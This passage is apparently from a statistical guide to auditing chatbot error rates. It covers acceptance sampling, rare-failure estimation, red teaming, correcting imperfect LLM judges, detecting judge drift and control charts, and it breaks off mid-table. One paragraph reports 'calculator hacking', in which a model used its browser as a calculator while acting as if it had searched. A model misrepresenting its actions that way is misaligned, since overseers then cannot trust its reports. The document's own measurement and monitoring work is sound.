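These risks apply to a single test with n and c fixed in advance. If a service that gives a failing response to 1% of prompts can retake the 300-prompt test with fresh prompts whenever it fails, it has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

Serious failures have their own estimand and also need their own plan. An auditor could write a strict plan for wrong election dates and a more lenient one for incomplete lists of accepted identification.

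### From bullets to an ISO standard

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig published their method of sampling inspection in the *Bell System Technical Journal* in 1929. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* explains that the US military applied it to bullets in the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship, while shipping them untested could have led to malfunctions in battle. The military's tables became the standard MIL-STD-105. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) recounts that the military later withdrew this standard, but that it survived as an American civilian standard and, internationally, as ISO 2859.

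The stated purposes of the third edition of ISO 2859-1, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (January 2026), are to put "economic and psychological pressure" on producers to keep their average quality at an agreed level and to limit the consumer's risk of accepting an occasional poor lot. The scheme is meant for a continuing series of lots, which is more like a weekly audit than a one-off certificate. Under its rules, inspectors can also stop sampling if quality deteriorates.

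### Where the factory analogy fails

A factory lot is finite, so an inspector can number the items and draw a random sample. If more than 7% of a lot of 43 instruments are faulty, then at least four are, and a sample of 22 has less than a 5% chance of missing them all. If the supply were unlimited and 7% of it were faulty, the inspector would need a sample of 42 for the same assurance.

A chatbot's failure rate is meaningful only for a stated distribution of questions, because prompts don't come in lots. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly defines reliability in terms of the probability of meeting each task in practice and a specified definition of failure. In the public-information audit, the sampling frame takes the place of the lot. If the frame leaves out a topic, the operating characteristic curve doesn't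 account for failures on it.

A public archive of real conversations is probably the closest an outsider can get to a lot. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, had newer GPT-5 models rewrite the last answer in each, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. For most kinds, the rates were on average within a factor of three of those in real ChatGPT traffic. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but too rough for applying a pass mark of 1%.

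Failures also cluster by topic. This doesn't affect the risk if the auditor draws every prompt separately and at random. But suppose the auditor draws 30 topics and writes ten questions on each, and the chatbot fails either all the questions on a topic or none. The 300 prompts then give only as much information as 30 independent ones. If the chatbot fails on 1% of topics, its chance of passing the plan that allows no failures (the public's risk) is 74% instead of 5%.

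Bullets stay the same after inspection, but a vendor can silently update a chatbot the day after it passes, so a pass should state the dates of the test. The judge of a chatbot's answers is also usually less reliable than a factory gauge. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) deals with certification by an imperfect AI judge, whose errors can cause both wrongful passes and wrongful failures. If a judge wrongly flags one good answer in 200, a service with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes the 532-prompt plan only 38% of the time. In a small audit, a person should check every answer the judge flags.

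### Asking more of the risky questions

Dividing the prompts into strata only modestly improved the estimate of the overall error rate, but it can help much more with rare failures if the auditor suspects where they occur. Suppose 5% of users' questions are about recently changed rules, and the chatbot fails seriously on 2% of those and never on the rest. The overall rate of serious failures is then 0.1%. In a simple random sample of 1,200 different prompts, the auditor expects 1.2 failures and has a 30% chance of seeing none. The standard error of the estimated rate is 0.09 percentage points, almost as large as the rate.

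Now the auditor takes 600 prompts about changed rules and 600 others. The expected number of failures is 12. After weighting by share of use, a failure on a changed rule counts as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 of a failure, and one on any other prompt would count as 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The estimate is 12 × 0.1/1,200 = 0.1%, which matches the true rate, and the standard error falls to 0.03 percentage points. A plain sample would need about 12,000 prompts to get the same standard error.

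The gain from oversampling depends on the auditor being right about where the failures are. Ordinary questions make up 95% of use, and by the rule of three, 600 answers to them without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to 0.5%, far above the estimated 0.1%. A single failure on an ordinary question would add 0.16 points to the estimate and more than double it. Oversampling therefore makes the estimate more precise for failures the auditor expected, but weakens protection against unexpected ones.

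Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used software to find the risky inputs. They took templates for school mathematics problems and generated about 100,000 versions of each by changing names and numbers. In three examples, each with a different model, a single value accounted for 81% to 86% of the failures. Most failures of the small open model gpt-oss-20b on a juggling problem occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Their method starts with a uniform sample, repeatedly shifts the sampling towards values that produced failures, and then reweights the results as above. It keeps some uniform sampling so that no failure gets a very large weight.

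In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. It also separated models that looked equally good. On one template, two models with over 99.9% accuracy had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of template and model with too few observed failures, so these figures cover only the templates on which the method could work. The method needs only the model's answers, so an outsider could use it on questions with a regular structure, such as the registration deadline for each type of voter in each state. It's less clear how to apply it to questions that people phrase freely.

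### Why a search for failures gives no rate

Red teaming is a search for prompts that make a model misbehave. If a red team finds 50 failures in 1,000 attempts, 5% is not an estimate of how often users encounter failures, because the testers kept changing their prompts to get more failures and nobody knows how likely users are to send similar ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, note that such a search finds where and how a model fails, but its results have no probabilistic interpretation. Reweighting the results can't fix this, because it requires knowing the probability of each prompt both in the sample and in real use.

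Even when the difficult prompts stay the same, comparing models on them may not show whether failures became more or less common in actual use. On OpenAI's set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, the share of unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% for GPT-5 to 4.1% for GPT-5.1. In actual ChatGPT traffic, the rate fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 answers.

Williams and colleagues compared the difficult prompts with a random sample of recent conversations, in which the new model wrote the next answer. In 13 cases they examined, the real rate of some type of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The random sample predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. The numbers are small, and random sampling also had failures. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each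 rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It also underestimated calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, while the real rate was 35 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between their test environment and the real service.

Red teaming is still the better way to discover that a failure is possible. An auditor who finds a serious failure should publish it as an example, and can then draw random prompts on the same topic to estimate how common it is.

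### Failures too rare for ordinary sampling

Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes around 10 million answers with plain random sampling. Detecting that a failure exists takes fewer. Williams and colleagues calculated a detection limit for new types of misbehaviour in about 700,000 sampled answers. They assumed that their audit would notice any type that occurred at least ten times, and allowed a 5% chance of missing at least one of up to ten new types. The resulting limit is 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. In acceptance sampling, this is a plan with n = 700,000 and c = 9. The rule of three would give a limit almost seven times lower, but it requires that the audit could spot a new type of failure from a single case.

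Testing each prompt once can also miss rare failures, because answers to the same prompt vary randomly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the top-scoring token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly drawn answers to each, 74% had received at least one. To estimate the probability of a harmful answer, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, drew answers from it, and weighted each by how likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain repetition.

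An outside auditor can't do the same with ChatGPT, because the method requires access to the model's internals. The method that Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) describe in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* also requires this access. It repeatedly shifts effort towards half-written answers that seem likely to end in a failure. Estimates of extremely small probabilities are also hard to check. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes new scoring rules for judging estimates of rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where plain sampling is infeasible.

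Another approach is to extrapolate from a smaller test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, even when that probability was low. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest prompts, on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extended it to predict the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But ten prompts are few to extrapolate from, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the result is sensitive to which prompts are in the test. Most of their experiments also used the model's own token probabilities, and an outsider without access to these would have to run each prompt a great many times instead.

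Eshra and colleagues estimate how often rare failures occur from the answers alone, using as few as 200. Their method turns random numbers into prompts by a fixed rule, so the probability of every prompt is known. It keeps the prompts with the worst answers, generates similar prompts, and repeats this until some answers are worse than the chosen limit. It then multiplies the fractions kept at each stage by the fraction of final answers that are worse than the limit. If two stages each keep the worst 10%, and 30% of the final answers are worse than the limit, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%.

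Eshra and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in this way for excessively long answers. Length suits the method because it increases gradually, so the software can measure whether it is getting closer to a failure, which it can't do for an error such as a wrong election date. The prompts are also strings of tokens that the rule generated, and Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often users encounter the behaviour.

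## Scoring answers when the judge makes mistakes or changes

The public-information audit's standard error of 1.32 points does not account for the judge's mistakes. If a judge marks one correct answer in twenty as wrong, a chatbot that answers every question correctly will appear to have a 5% error rate.

### People, rules and model judges

A scoring rule is a short program that compares each answer with a key. It costs almost nothing to run, and it gives the same answer the same score until somebody edits the rule. Rules work well for answers with a fixed form, such as a multiple-choice letter, but badly for free text. For example, a rule that searches for "October 5" will wrongly reject "5 October" and wrongly accept "the deadline is no longer October 5".

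People understand free text, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. A model judge is a language model that receives the question, the key, the answer and scoring instructions. It can score 1,200 answers in minutes, but its scores can depend on how the auditor words the instructions.

Setting the judge's temperature to zero doesn't solve this. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, gave the open model Qwen3.6-27B 48 wordings of the same judging task. At temperature zero, its verdicts hardly varied between repeats of one wording, but they depended on the wording almost five times as much as at temperature 1. A likely reason is that at temperature 1 a borderline case can go either way under any wording, while at zero it goes the same way each time under a given wording. A judge's consistent verdicts may therefore reflect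 only how its instructions were worded.

The public-information audit could sensibly use rules to score dates and amounts, a model to score everything else, and people to check a random sample of both.

### Rubrics, blinding and double scoring

A rubric is the written standard that judges apply. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used five criteria for answers to doctors' questions: accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, each scored from 0 to 5. An audit that counts errors needs a yes-or-no rule instead. The rubric might be:

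> Mark the answer wrong if a person who followed it would miss a deadline, go to the wrong place or bring a document that officials would not accept. Leaving out one of several valid options is not an error. Use the answer key for the day the chatbot answered.

The second sentence matters a great deal, since counting incomplete answers as errors moved ISD's rate from 12% to 29%.

The auditor should hide the vendor's name and the collection date from the judge, and mix answers from earlier rounds with new ones in random order. A judge who has read that a chatbot got worse may look harder for mistakes in its latest answers. Blinding is never complete, because an answer's style or a mention of recent news can reveal which vendor it came from and when.

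In double scoring, two people score the same answers independently and a third settles the differences. The raw rate of agreement can be misleading. If two people each flag 10% of answers at random, they agree 82% of the time, because both usually say "correct". *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

Two scorers who agree on 90% of the answers in this example have a kappa of only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

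In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), three researchers compared 400 pairs of chatbot answers with the models' names hidden, choosing the better answer or calling a tie. The study excluded one researcher under quality criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 66.5% of the pairs, a kappa of 0.48. These judgments were matters of taste, and people should agree more often on whether an answer gives the right registration deadline. If they don't, the rubric probably needs rewriting before anyone uses it to instruct a model.

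### Correcting the observed error rate

A judge has two separate success rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of wrong answers it flags, and *specificity* is the share of correct answers it passes. Suppose the judge in the public-information audit has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In a typical round, 120 of the 1,200 answers are wrong.

| | Answers | Flagged, specificity 95% | Flagged, specificity 93% |
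|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 120 | 108 | 108 |
| Correct | 1,080 | 54 | 76 |
| Total | 1,200 | 162 (13.5%) | 184 (15.3%) |

The observed error rate is 13.5%, although the true rate is 10%. If the judge's specificity then falls to 93%, the observed rate rises to 15.3% without any change in the chatbot. That 1.8-point rise is nearly as large as the smallest change the panel can reliably detect with perfect scoring.

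The correction starts from the two sources of flags, wrong answers that the judge catches and correct answers that it flags by mistake:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed = true × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

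In the example, (0.135 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085/0.85 = 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works only while the two rates stay the same. After the slip to 93%, an auditor who still used 95% would get a corrected rate of 12.1%.

### The uncertainty of the correction

Nobody knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. The auditor estimates them from answers that people have also scored, and the resulting uncertainty belongs in the interval. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate, which for an error rate is

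(V + (1 − true)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + true² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here V is the variance of the observed rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that people have scored. (For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures before computing the interval.)

Suppose people have scored a separate random sample of 400 answers to different prompts and found 40 wrong. If the judge's mistakes are independent from answer to answer, the corrected rate has a standard error of 2.0 points, and the 95% interval is roughly 6% to 14%. An interval around the uncorrected 13.5% would be narrower, from about 11% to 16%, but would miss the true rate.

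Lee and colleagues simulated a poor judge that accepted 30% of incorrect answers. With 1,000 judged and 200 hand-scored answers, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

However, the correction makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the corrected error rate has a standard error of 2.0 points, while the 400 hand-scored answers alone would give 1.5. Even with unlimited judged answers, the corrected rate's standard error would only fall to 1.3. Lee and colleagues made the same comparison for seven model judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and hand-scoring alone was more precise than any of the corrected judges. On an easier test, a corrected judge was more precise than hand-scoring alone.

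The correction suits a weekly audit because the auditor can reuse the 400 hand-scored answers for as long as the judge stays the same. Errors in the estimated specificity also cancel when the auditor subtracts one week's rate from another's. The judge's random mistakes don't cancel, and they raise the standard error of a weekly change on the panel from 0.71 points to about 1.3. The smallest change the auditor can reliably detect therefore grows from 2.0 points to 3.6, but the auditor could still detect a rise from 10% to 15%.

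At a low error rate, most of the uncertainty comes from false flags, so the auditor needs many hand-scored correct answers to estimate the specificity. A random sample would therefore be better here than a set with 200 wrong and 200 correct answers.

The divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is the best single warning sign. Dividing by 0.85 magnifies errors slightly, while dividing by 0.2 multiplies them by five. The divisor can also differ between chatbots. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the model Mistral Large judged biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The divisor was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but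 only 0.09 for Gemma's.

Auditors should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each vendor, and again when a chatbot's style visibly changes. They should publish both rates, with their intervals, next to the raw and corrected results. Fiedler adds that when the divisor is small, auditors should make a weaker claim, because no formula will make the estimate reliable.

### Prediction-powered inference

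Another method skips sensitivity and specificity and measures the judge's average mistake directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any situation with many cheap predictions and a few trusted measurements. For averages, it is a version of what survey statisticians call the difference estimator. In the public-information audit it would work like this:

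1. The model judge scores all 1,200 answers and flags 13.5%.
2. The auditor picks 200 prompts at random and takes one answer to each. A person scores these 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.
3. The auditor compares the two sets of scores. Typically the judge has flagged 27 of the 200 and the person 20, a gap of 3.5 points.
4. The auditor subtracts the gap from the judge's average: 13.5% − 3.5% = 10%.

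The uncertainty comes partly from the 1,200 answers and partly from measuring the gap on only 200. Together these give a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.1 for the 200 hand scores alone. This small gain hardly justifies using the judge, whose many false flags make the gap noisy. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would give a standard error of 1.5 points. As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains, poor predictions reduce precision but do not make the result invalid.

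In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) improved the method by adjusting the weight given to the judge's scores. If the judge is useless, that weight is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the hand scores. In the example, the best weight is a little over a half and reduces the standard error to 1.8 points. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that with large samples even the unweighted method is more precise than the correction based on sensitivity and specificity.

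This advantage depends on drawing the hand-scored answers from the same population as the rest, so if the chatbot changes, the auditor has to score some answers by hand in every round. Lee and colleagues show that the method becomes biased if the true error rate differs between the two sets. Suppose the chatbot's error rate has risen to 15%, but the auditor still uses the old gap of 3.5 points. The judge now flags 17.75% of the answers, and subtracting 3.5 points gives 14.25%. Correcting by sensitivity and specificity would still give 15%.

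Fresh hand scores also protect against a change in the judge. If its specificity falls to 93%, the measured gap grows to 5.3 points and the corrected rate stays at 10%. But 200 hand-scored answers a week add up to more than 10,000 a year, and an auditor who can't score that many needs a less laborious way to notice that the judge has changed.

### Anchor sets

A model judge behind an API can change without notice, just like the chatbot it scores. To detect such changes, the auditor can keep an anchor set, which is a fixed collection of answers with fixed human scores, and regularly have the current judge re-score those answers. Chatbot updates cannot alter these answers, so a lasting shift in the judge's scores means that the judge has changed.

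Small shifts in the judge's accuracy are hard to detect. In an anchor set with 360 correct answers, a drop in specificity from 95% to 93% adds only about seven false flags to the usual 18. If the judge's verdicts vary from one scoring to the next, chance could easily produce such a difference in a single week. To detect the shift, the auditor would need several weeks of re-scoring or more anchors.

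A judge can also be checked on fresh answers. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed judge that human reviewers check every week on about 300 newly sampled texts. The judge passes if its agreement with the reviewers stays within a band that widens when they disagree more with one another. It passed every week of a large online trial, although the reviewers repeatedly noticed kinds of failure that the agreement scores did not reveal. Fresh texts show whether the judge can handle new material, but a drop in agreement could come from a change in either the judge or the material. With fixed anchors, only a change in the judge can cause a drop.

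### Li's test of whether the chatbot or the judge changed

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) combines anchors with continuous monitoring. In its main set-up, a cheap model scores every answer in a stream, and a stronger model, the judge, scores a random 30% of them. An e-process, a running measure of evidence that can be checked at any time without raising the false-alarm rate, tests these scores for a decline. After every five answers in the stream, the judge re-scores one of 200 anchors, picked at random. A second e-process tracks the gap between the judge's score and the human score, and an alarm means that the gap has moved up or down from its starting value, which need not be zero.

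A guard-window rule turns the two alarms into a verdict:

- If neither e-process gives an alarm, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchors give an alarm before the main alarm, or within a set number of answers after it, the verdict is "judge".
- If the main alarm sounds and no anchor alarm has come by the end of that window, the verdict is "system", meaning the chatbot.

The window is necessary because a judge that becomes stricter also lowers the chatbot's scores, and the main e-process may react before the anchors do.

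Li tested the rule on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers with human ratings, and on TL;DR, a set of summaries. Each run had 1,200 answers, with any change starting at the 300th. In one test, the judge silently switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which shifted average ratings, mostly upwards, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, the same judge received stricter instructions, which lowered most ratings and contaminated the main monitor. In half of the 120 runs with the stricter judge, the chatbot also got worse.

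| | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent upgrade identified as a judge change | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Stricter judge identified, window of 300 answers | 110 of 120 runs | 120 of 120 runs |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, anchor e-process | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, rolling z-test | 75% | 67% |

The rolling z-test, which Li describes as the industry's default, checks the gap over recent answers at the 5% level every time a new score arrives. Repeating the test this often makes a false alarm more likely.

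The good results depended on having enough anchors. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring per 20 answers, the method detected the silent upgrade in only 4 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2. Even with 200 anchors, the typical delay was about 500 answers, or a little under half a weekly round of the public-information audit. A shorter window also led to more errors. The rule wrongly attributed the effect of the stricter judge to the chatbot in 10 of the 120 HelpSteer2 runs with a window of 300 answers, and in 29 with a window of 50.

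In 53 of the 110 successes out of 120, the chatbot had got worse but the verdict did not report it. When the chatbot and the judge both change, the rule gives the verdict "judge" by design, and Li counts this as correct. The auditor then has to repair or replace the judge and check the chatbot again. The rule also never attributed the judge's silent upgrade to the chatbot, partly because the main monitor detects only falling scores and the new judge mostly gave higher ones. When only the chatbot changed, the rule identified the decline in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs, missed it in 17 and attributed it to the judge in 2.

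The anchors are also pooled across topics, so a change in how the judge scores one topic may go undetected. The human scores have to stay valid too. In an audit of voting rules, a new law could make an anchor's score obsolete, so the judge should receive the answer key from the day of the original answer. An anchor alarm shows that the judge has changed, but a main alarm without an anchor alarm doesn't prove that the chatbot has, since the auditor's own software or events in the world can also cause a main alarm.

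### Freezing the judge and re-scoring old answers

An auditor can avoid most judge drift by downloading an open-weight model and keeping its weights, instructions and serving software fixed. Messing notes that MLCommons, the group behind the AILuminate safety test, similarly replaced a panel of judges with a deterministic evaluator it had trained itself.

A judge model whose version is fixed can still make mistakes, and it will keep making them. Awuni and colleagues used fixed versions of four open model families to choose the better of two answers. When they swapped the order of the answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases. A judge choosing at random would do so only half the time, so the order was influencing the verdicts. Scoring one answer at a time against an answer key avoids this order effect.

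A change in style can also affect a frozen judge's scores. In the medical comparison by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher out of eight, after adjustment for which model wrote it. The longer answers may have been better, but a frozen judge could also score a chatbot higher after an update that only made it wordier.

The auditor will eventually want a better judge, which can re-score the old rounds if the audit has saved every answer. Suppose the old judge flagged 13.5% of March's answers and the new one flags 11.5% of the same answers. The two-point difference comes from the judges, so the auditor should compare April with the re-scored March figure. Fiedler points out that the new judge can also score the existing hand-scored answers, which gives its sensitivity and specificity without more hand-scoring. Re-scoring a full year means about 62,000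 answers, so an auditor on a small budget could re-score only the last few rounds and start a new series from there.

### Judges that favour related models

Ansari and colleagues had eight models each answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges placed the same answer. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Judges favoured answers from their own model family by a similar amount, though that figure includes their own answers. Removing the rubric made little difference, and showing the models' names slightly reduced the effect, so blinding won't solve the problem. The doctors' own review was still incomplete, so it was not yet known whose rankings were closer to expert opinion.

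Awuni and colleagues found a smaller preference in four judges that never scored their own answers. Each supported answers from its own model family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. Familiarity may explain much of this preference, because each judge found the wording of related models easier to predict.

Other tests found little or nothing. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human scores of the same answers and found no significant preference in any of three model families. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong pattern either, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge.

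The two studies that found a clear preference asked judges to choose between answers, which depends more on taste than checking a date against a key does. Even in the medical study, the preference was much less consistent in the rubric scores than in the rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. The effect may be small in an audit with a yes-or-no rubric, but an auditor shouldn't assume so. An auditor can easily choose a judge from a company whose chatbot is not in the audit. If that isn't possible, the auditor can use the hand-scored answers to check whether the judge misses more errors in its own family's answers than in the others'.

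## Control charts for a score tracked over time

Each round of the public-information audit produces one error rate, and the rates differ from week to week even if nothing has changed. The auditor can use a control chart to decide which differences to investigate. We assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes. A real judge's random errors would add noise and widen the chart's limits.

### Setting up the chart

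Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, divide the work into four phases: choosing and collecting the data, studying a baseline, monitoring, and maintaining the chart. For the audit, the procedure after the first phase would be:

1. Run the audit for a baseline period. The usual advice, which QI Macros' *Want to Change Control Limit Calculations on a Control Chart?* repeats, is 20 to 25 points.
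2. Average the baseline error rates to get the centre line, here 10%.
3. Estimate the standard deviation from one round to the next, and draw a limit three standard deviations above the centre line and another three below.
4. Check the baseline against these limits. If a round lies outside them for a reason the auditor can identify, such as error pages counted as wrong answers, remove it and recalculate.
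5. Freeze the limits, plot every new round, and investigate any point outside them.

On the fixed panel, chance variation between repeats gives a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the limits are 8.5% and 11.5%.

Most software would draw wider limits than the correct chart. It would use the standard chart for proportions, the p-chart, which assumes a binomial distribution, in which every answer is independent and has the same chance of being wrong. For 1,200 answers this gives a standard deviation of 0.87 points and limits of 7.4% and 12.6%. The p-chart treats differences between prompts as weekly noise, although the same prompts return every week. If the error rate rises to 12%, the correct chart signals in about 84% of rounds and the p-chart in only 12%.

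A baseline of 25 weekly rounds takes almost six months, and the standard deviation estimated from it is still typically off by about 15%. If the estimate is 15% too low, a chart that should give a false alarm every 370 rounds gives one about every 93. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a textbook on quality control, recommends widening the limits to allow for this error. In its example with 100 baseline observations, the multiplier for one type of chart increases from 2.94 to 3.38, and the time between false alarms then has a 90% probability of reaching its target.

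Repeating each prompt lets the auditor start sooner, because the share of prompts with mixed answers in the first round gives an estimate of the 0.5-point standard deviation. In the second week, the auditor can compare the two rounds. The difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.5 = 0.71 points, so the provisional limits are 3 × 0.71 = 2.1 points either side of zero.

### Average run length

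The average run length is the average number of rounds until the chart gives a signal. If each round has the same chance q of a signal, the average run length is 1/q. It should be long while the chatbot is unchanged and short after a real change. If scores are normally distributed and the chart's limits are three standard deviations from the mean, each round has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm, so one occurs about every 370 rounds, or once in seven years of weekly audits. A rise from 10% to 12% takes 1.2 rounds to detect on average, but a rise to 10.5% has only a 2.3% chance of a signal in each round and takes about 44.

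Individual waiting times vary widely around these averages. Even with an average run length of 370 rounds, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is 13%. The half-point rise goes unnoticed for more than 100 rounds about one time in ten.

Setting the limits at three standard deviations is a convention. As Zwetsloot and colleagues explain, Shewhart justified it with an inequality that holds for any distribution and guarantees only that at most about 11% of points from a stable process fall outside the limits. The audit plan allows one false alarm a year, an average run length of 52 rounds. With limits at 2.34 standard deviations, or 8.8% and 11.2%, the audit would meet this target and detect the half-point rise in about 11 rounds instead of 44.

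### When the service itself fluctuates

Suppose the baseline rounds vary by 0.8 points instead of the 0.5 that the repeats predict. The service itself must be fluctuating, perhaps because web results or traffic change. The limits should be 7.6% and 12.4%. If the auditor kept them at 8.5% and 11.5%, the chart would give a false alarm about once every 16 rounds.

Wider limits make the chart less sensitive, and it now signals a rise to 12% in only 31% of rounds. More repeats would help little. The variance is 0.8² = 0.64, of which 0.5² = 0.25 comes from chance variation between answers and 0.39 from the service. If the service's fluctuation affects the whole round, even unlimited repeats would leave a standard deviation of √0.39, or 0.62 points.

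An *individuals chart* measures the total variation directly. To estimate the standard deviation, the auditor takes the absolute difference between each round's score and the previous one, averages these differences and divides by 1.128, the ratio of the average difference to the standard deviation for normally distributed values. An average difference of 0.9 points gives a standard deviation of 0.8. This method is safer here than calculating the ordinary standard deviation, because a lasting shift in the middle of the baseline affects only one of the differences.

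Overdispersion is variation beyond what the binomial distribution predicts, and it is most obvious in very large samples. *Chapter 14 Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* uses 20 weeks of data from English emergency departments, which treated roughly 280,000 patients a week. The share of patients seen within four hours ranged from 94.6% to 96.2%. Binomial limits would be only 0.12 percentage points either side of the average, so the chart would flag most weeks as unusual.

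Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, corrects the limits with one extra factor. For each round, the auditor divides the distance from the centre line by the binomial standard deviation. The average absolute difference between successive results, divided by 1.128, is the factor. The limits are then

centre line ± 3 × binomial standard deviation × factor

A factor of 1 gives the ordinary p-chart. If every round has the same number of answers, Laney's chart is identical to the individuals chart, so the public-information audit needs Laney's version only when outages cause the number of answers to differ between rounds.

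The factor can also be below 1. For the panel, it is 0.5/0.87 = 0.58 without fluctuations in the service and 0.8/0.87 = 0.92 with them. In the second case the plain p-chart would look nearly right, but only by coincidence, because it includes constant differences between prompts and leaves out the week-to-week fluctuations in the service. An auditor should therefore compare the measured variation with the 0.5 points that the repeats predict.

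### Adding up small deviations

Shewhart's chart tests each round separately, so ten rounds slightly above the centre line produce no signal. Adding rules about runs of points on the same side of the line can fix this, but it also makes false alarms much more frequent. Two other charts combine the current round with earlier ones.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, dates from 1954. It first expresses each error rate as a number of standard deviations from the centre line, here y = (error rate − 10)/0.5. It then keeps two running sums, one for rises and one for falls:

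C⁺ = max(0, previous C⁺ + y − k)

C⁻ = max(0, previous C⁻ − y − k)

The reference value k is usually half the shift the auditor wants to detect. Subtracting k pulls the sums back towards zero while nothing has changed. The chart gives an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold h. Machine-learning software often offers this procedure under the name "Page–Hinkley test", and *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) notes that the two are mathematically equivalent.

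The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, keeps a running average in which older rounds count for less and less:

z = λ × error rate + (1 − λ) × previous z

After the first few rounds, the limits of an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart are L × standard deviation × √(λ/(2 − λ)) either side of the centre line. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, each limit is 0.49 points from the centre line, so the upper limit is 10.49%.

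Suppose the true error rate is 10% for three weeks and then rises to 11%. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the calculation could go like this:

| Week | Error rate | y | C⁺ | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 0.4 | 0 | 10.04% |
| 2 | 9.6% | −0.8 | 0 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 10.04% |
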